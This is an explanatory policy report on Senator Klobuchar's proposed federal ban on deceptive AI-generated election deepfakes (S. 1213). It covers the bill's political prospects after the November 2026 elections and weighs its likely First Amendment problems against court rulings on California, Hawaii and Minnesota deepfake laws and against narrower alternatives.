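Klobuchar won the Minnesota governorship on 3 November 2026, defeating the Republican Lisa Demuth. Her bill would not have protected her in that race because it covers only candidates for federal office. She takes office on 4 January and must leave the Senate by then.

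The governor of Minnesota fills a vacant Senate seat by appointment. MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota’s next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?* (2026) explained that either the outgoing governor, Tim Walz, or Klobuchar will make the appointment, depending on when she resigns from the Senate. She has suggested that she will make it herself, according to CBS News' *Governor-elect Amy Klobuchar indicates she'll appoint her temporary U.S. Senate successor*.

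Skinner (2026), in *Amy Klobuchar exits Senate*, named Representative Kelly Morrison, former representative Angie Craig and Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, as possible appointees. None of them appears to have made a commitment on the deepfake bill. The appointee will serve only until a special election on 2 November 2027, after a primary on 10 August, and will have to campaign for most of that time to keep the seat. MPR News expected it to be the country's only Senate race that year (*With Klobuchar heading to the governor's office, another election is right around*, 2026). The candidates would be covered individuals if Congress had passed the ban by then.

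Susan Collins lost her seat to the Democrat Troy Jackson on the same night (Stanton, 2026, *Troy Jackson beats Susan Collins, ousting Maine GOP veteran*). Her defeat leaves Hawley as the only Republican among the remaining Senate sponsors. His term runs until January 2031.

Chris Coons won another six-year term in November (Byrne, 2026, *Sen. Coons wins easy reelection, securing another 6 years in U.S. Senate*). Michael Bennet ran for governor of Colorado but lost the Democratic primary on 30 June (Paul, 2026, *Phil Weiser overcomes big spending, name ID to beat Michael Bennet*). His Senate term lasts until January 2029. Hawley, Coons or Bennet could take over the bill, but none seems to have announced plans to.

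Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will control the committees from January 2027, which should make another markup easier to get. But S. 2770 cleared a Democratic committee in 2024 and still failed on the floor of a Senate that Democrats controlled. A new version would also need unanimous consent or 60 votes in the Senate. If it passed both houses, it would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. More Republican support would help at every stage, but the bill has just lost one of its few Republican supporters.

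## Whether the ban could survive a free speech challenge

As written, S. 1213 would probably struggle to survive a free speech challenge, and courts would take some of Deb Fischer's free speech objections seriously. The bill is narrower than the California and Hawaii deepfake laws that federal judges have struck down, but it covers unpaid posts by private individuals at any time of year, and a deepfake can violate it without harming anyone.

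### Fischer's objections

MeriTalk reported that at the May 2024 markup, Fischer called the ban and Klobuchar's disclaimer bill over-inclusive and said they would burden speech and seek to override state law. The Congressional Record shows that she raised further objections to the ban on the Senate floor that July. She said it used vague terms, would cover commonly used editing programs, and reused parts of the For the People Act, a Democratic bill to overhaul voting and campaign finance law.

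Her claim that the bill "greatly expands the regulation of protected speech" is largely right, since federal campaign law mostly regulates money and this ban would reach unpaid posts. Klobuchar replied that Hawley would not back an overly broad bill and that lawyers from both parties had tailored it narrowly, but neither reply addresses this point. A fake can reach millions of people without any ad spending, which is a practical reason to cover unpaid posts, but covering them makes the bill harder to defend.

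The bill doesn't define terms such as "materially" and "satire", which supports the complaint that it is vague. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, told the Senate Rules Committee in September 2023 that courts are well equipped to apply a materiality test. They may be, but people have to decide whether to post something before any court has ruled on it. The requirement that they act knowingly gives them some protection.

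Fischer overstated the threat to editing software when she told the Senate that the bill would prohibit political ads that include AI-generated audio or visuals. It would prohibit only deceptive ones. Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, had raised a harder case at the hearing when he asked whether the Biden campaign might break such a law by using AI software to make the president look younger in photographs. Neil Chilson thought it might, and asked why the law should treat software differently from makeup and lighting. Klobuchar answered that the bill was not aimed at cosmetic changes.

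A court would probably agree with her, but the ban has no explicit exception for cosmetic edits. Her disclaimer bill has one, which she told the Senate she added after feedback at the hearing. Copying it into the ban would remove most of this objection. Chilson also warned that campaign lawyers would be especially cautious if a violation counted as defamation per se, and Klobuchar's 2024 substitute dropped that clause.

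The link to the For the People Act is plausible, because the stray phrase "prior to election" in one of the bill's headings looks like a leftover from an older text that the drafters adapted. But the bill's origins don't affect whether it is constitutional.

Klobuchar said the bill concerned only federal elections and left the states' own rules alone. This is true of races for governor or a state legislature. But the 1971 act overrides state laws on federal elections, so S. 1213 might displace state deepfake laws as they apply to candidates for Congress and the presidency. If Congress left the matter to the states, however, some federal candidates might not be covered. A Louisiana law of June 2026 requires AI warnings on certain campaign ads but excludes federal candidates, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle*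 (2026).

### What the First Amendment allows

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Four justices refused to exclude false speech as a whole from First Amendment protection. Two more agreed that the law was invalid but applied a less demanding test, so the case did not set a single test for all bans on lies.

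A court would probably apply strict scrutiny to S. 1213, because the bill singles out speech by its subject and by whether it is false. The government would have to prove that the ban serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest.

Congress and the states have more freedom to punish fraud and defamation than other false speech. Fraud generally requires that someone relied on a falsehood and suffered a loss. A public official who sues for defamation must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

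S. 1213 resembles defamation law in its burden of proof and its requirement that the defendant acted knowingly. Unlike defamation law, it does not require damage to anyone's reputation, and a candidate who sues does not have to prove that any voter believed the fake or acted on it. The government could therefore argue that a suit over a damaging deepfake is much like an ordinary defamation case, but that argument would not justify the whole ban.

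Trevor Potter was confident at the 2023 hearing that a narrow ban would be constitutional. He said the government has a compelling interest in the integrity of elections and nobody has a First Amendment right to defraud voters intentionally. He would still allow a candidate to misdescribe an opponent's position or quote a speech misleadingly, because the opponent did say those words and the two sides can argue about their meaning. He argued that inventing speech is different because it falsifies who is speaking.

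Ari Cohn, free speech counsel at the technology policy group TechFreedom, doubted that AI posed a unique threat, citing a study that found political deepfakes no more credible than other manipulated media. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, countered with a 2020 study in which 85 percent of viewers found deepfakes credible. Both findings can be true, since people may believe deepfakes and cruder fakes equally often. Cohn made a good argument against singling out AI, but it does not show that deepfakes are harmless.

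He also said that people had promptly identified the AI-generated media in the campaign so far. This was more reassuring in 2023 than it is now. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had found at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI, backed by nearly $80 million in spending. About 70 percent of the ads did not disclose the use of AI. The count includes harmless uses, so it does not show how many ads misled anyone.

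Cohn's criticisms of the ban's scope have held up better. He said a law limited to AI would not cover deceptive editing done by other means, yet a ban on AI-generated political media would apply to anyone, anywhere, however small the audience. When Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked about realistic footage of a candidate saying things they never said, Cohn broadly agreed that the government could regulate it in principle. He did not know how to write a law that would pass strict scrutiny, so he and Potter disagreed mostly about drafting.

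They also disagreed about whether candidates could correct the record. Cohn said he had rarely seen a falsehood that the truth could not counter. Potter asked the committee to imagine a fake recording of a candidate making racist and misogynist comments. Voters who thought they had heard the candidate say those things might not believe a denial.

### The state laws in court

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026. Twenty-eight required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas banned some deepfakes even if they carried a warning. Most of the laws date from 2024 or later, so courts have tested only a few of them.

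Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris parody that Elon Musk reposted, challenged California's AB 2839, as did the satirical site The Babylon Bee and another plaintiff. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked the law temporarily in October 2024 and permanently on 29 August 2025. In the later ruling, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest and cited the fake Biden robocalls as an example.

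The California law failed because it let almost anyone who received a deepfake sue, even over a repost, and punished content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm. Mendez also found it unconstitutionally vague. He thought suits for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement already offered some remedies, and that California had not shown why fact-checking and public education would fail. He suggested a narrower law might allow suits only by candidates who had actually been harmed, or cover only false statements about matters such as when and where to vote.

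S. 1213 goes partway toward that suggestion, because it lets only candidates sue but does not require them to show harm.

Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down Hawaii's deepfake law on 30 January 2026. The law exempted any deepfake with a suitable label, but Park held in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that requiring the label was itself a limit on speech that had to pass strict scrutiny. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), Calvert called the decision an important victory for satire.

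Some of Park's reasoning would also count against Klobuchar's bill. She objected that Hawaii treated broadcasters more leniently than other speakers, and S. 1213 has separate exceptions for broadcasters and publications. She also expected candidates to sue only over fakes that hurt them, so a law neutral on its face would mainly punish criticism. The same would probably happen under S. 1213, which formally covers flattering fakes but relies mostly on candidates to enforce it.

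Minnesota's law has survived so far, although no court has upheld it against the First Amendment. Kohls challenged it in *Kohls v. Ellison* with Mary Franson, a state representative who had voted for it and later shared the Harris video without a label. On 9 February 2026, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block the law, in an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). It held that Kohls lacked standing, the real or threatened injury a person needs to sue, because the law did not cover videos he had labeled as parody. Franson had standing but had waited 16 months to sue. The court left the constitutional question for the trial judge.

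In March, Kohls and Franson asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that Minnesota's law has no exception for parody or labeled content and that the judges invented one. S. 1213 would avoid that dispute because it expressly exempts satire. But the exemption might make the bill harder for satirists to challenge, since a court following the Eighth Circuit's approach could find that the ban does not apply to them. Park asked only whether a law arguably covered the plaintiffs' speech, which is an easier test for them to meet.

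X has brought its own case, *X Corp. v. Ellison*. In July 2025 the trial court paused the company's constitutional claims while the Kohls appeal went ahead, but let X argue that Section 230 overrides Minnesota's law (internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). In the latest known ruling, on 2 December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino found that X lacked standing to make the Section 230 argument. She did not address the First Amendment (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). X then amended its complaint. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, has asked for dismissal, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

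| | California, AB 2839 | Hawaii, Act 191 | Minnesota | S. 1213 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can go to court | The government and anyone who received the deepfake | State authorities, people depicted, candidates and groups representing voters | Prosecutors, people depicted and injured candidates | Federal candidates and probably the FEC |
| State of mind | Knowing distribution, with knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard for the truth | Recklessness | Under the 2023 text, knew or should have known it was a deepfake, and meant to hurt a candidate or influence an election | Knowing distribution to influence an election or solicit funds |
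| Parody | Exempt only with a label | No exemption | No written exemption, but the Eighth Circuit excluded Kohls's labeled parodies | Exempt without a label |
| Effect of a label on other deepfakes | Allows candidates to share deepfakes of themselves | Exempts the deepfake if the label meets detailed rules | No automatic exemption | No automatic exemption |
| Time window | From 120 days before an election to 60 days after | From February of an even-numbered year through the general election | 90 days before an election, later extended to cover party conventions and absentee voting | None |
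| Outcome in court | Struck down | Struck down | In force; First Amendment challenges continue | Not law |

S. 1213's provisions on parody and on who can sue compare well with those of the two failed laws. Its lack of a time window is a clear weakness. The case for stopping a deepfake is strongest just before a vote, when a candidate has little time to respond, but the bill also covers fakes posted two years earlier, when there is plenty of time to correct them.

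Texas's 2019 ban is narrower. It covers only fabricated videos distributed within 30 days of an election, with intent both to deceive and to injure a candidate or influence the result. In *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) compared it favorably with California's law, but acknowledged that it had not faced a comparable challenge and that a Texas appeals court had struck down a broader provision of the same statute. Maryland's ban took effect only in June 2026. It is closer to a fraud law than S. 1213 is because it requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, but it does not define that harm.

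### Would a narrower law do the job?

The obvious alternative to a ban is to require disclaimers. Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, proposed this in March 2024 with the AI Transparency in Elections Act, which covered political ads substantially generated by AI. In the floor debate printed in the Congressional Record, Klobuchar said the bill was legally sound because the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disclosure laws. Fischer objected that it resembled two failed bills on campaign disclosure and would create new federal burdens on speech.

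Cohn had already questioned the comparison with existing disclosures, because those identify who is paying for or delivering a message, while an AI label discloses how it was made. He also expected voters to ignore the labels if nearly every ad carried one. The bill's exception for minor edits partly addresses that concern. Park's ruling is a more serious problem because it suggests that some courts would apply strict scrutiny to required labels too. Even so, a label restricts speech less than a ban, and a judge reviewing S. 1213 would want to know why labels were not enough.

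Klobuchar told the Senate that some deepfakes need more than a disclaimer, and some evidence supports this. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, described by the Kansas Press Association, warning labels made people less likely to believe the claims in misleading AI-generated posts. But labels that only identified the content as AI-generated did little to change people's willingness to share it. Other research found that such labels can make people doubt accurate headlines.

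Labels can get lost as well. Kohls put the word "parody" in the title of his YouTube video but not in the video itself, so the word did not appear when Musk and Franson shared the footage on X. A notice built into the picture would have been harder to lose. The government could use this evidence to defend a ban, but it would still have to explain why a clear, permanent label would fail. Its best answer may be that people who want to deceive voters will not label their work, although a disclaimer law could punish them for leaving the label off.

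Adam Schiff and Ro Khanna's AI Ads Act would instead extend the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation to material that AI produced in whole or in part, according to IANS. The bill would also apply to anyone who falsely claims to act for a candidate or a political committee, including a made-up committee. This would close much of the gap that the FEC left in 2024.

The AI Ads Act is probably easier to defend than S. 1213 because it targets impersonation, but it might miss some of the deepfakes that Klobuchar wants to stop. If courts kept the FEC's test, the act would not clearly cover a campaign that ran, under its own name, a deepfake of its opponent. The AI Ads Act would also drop the requirement that a misrepresentation be damaging to another candidate or party. That would make violations easier to prove but weaken the comparison with ordinary fraud, which requires a loss.

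Powers Gardner and Cleland would have the law prohibit certain conduct, whatever technology is used. This conduct includes lying about how to vote, impersonating candidates or election officials, and fabricating endorsements. A rule against telling voters the wrong election date would apply whether the caller used a cloned voice or hired an actor, and legislators would not have to update it when the software changed. This answers Cohn's objection that AI-only laws ignore older forms of deception. But the two acknowledge that neutrality about technology is not enough for a law to survive. California's law covered any "digitally created or modified" content and still failed.

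They would also limit such laws to the period just before voting, require intent to deceive voters or keep them from voting, and focus on campaigns, political committees and paid consultants. Confining S. 1213 to campaigns and paid political messages in the last weeks before an election would make it much easier to defend. The narrower bill would also exempt an unpaid post by a private citizen, such as the fake Elizabeth Warren video that Klobuchar used to argue for the bill.
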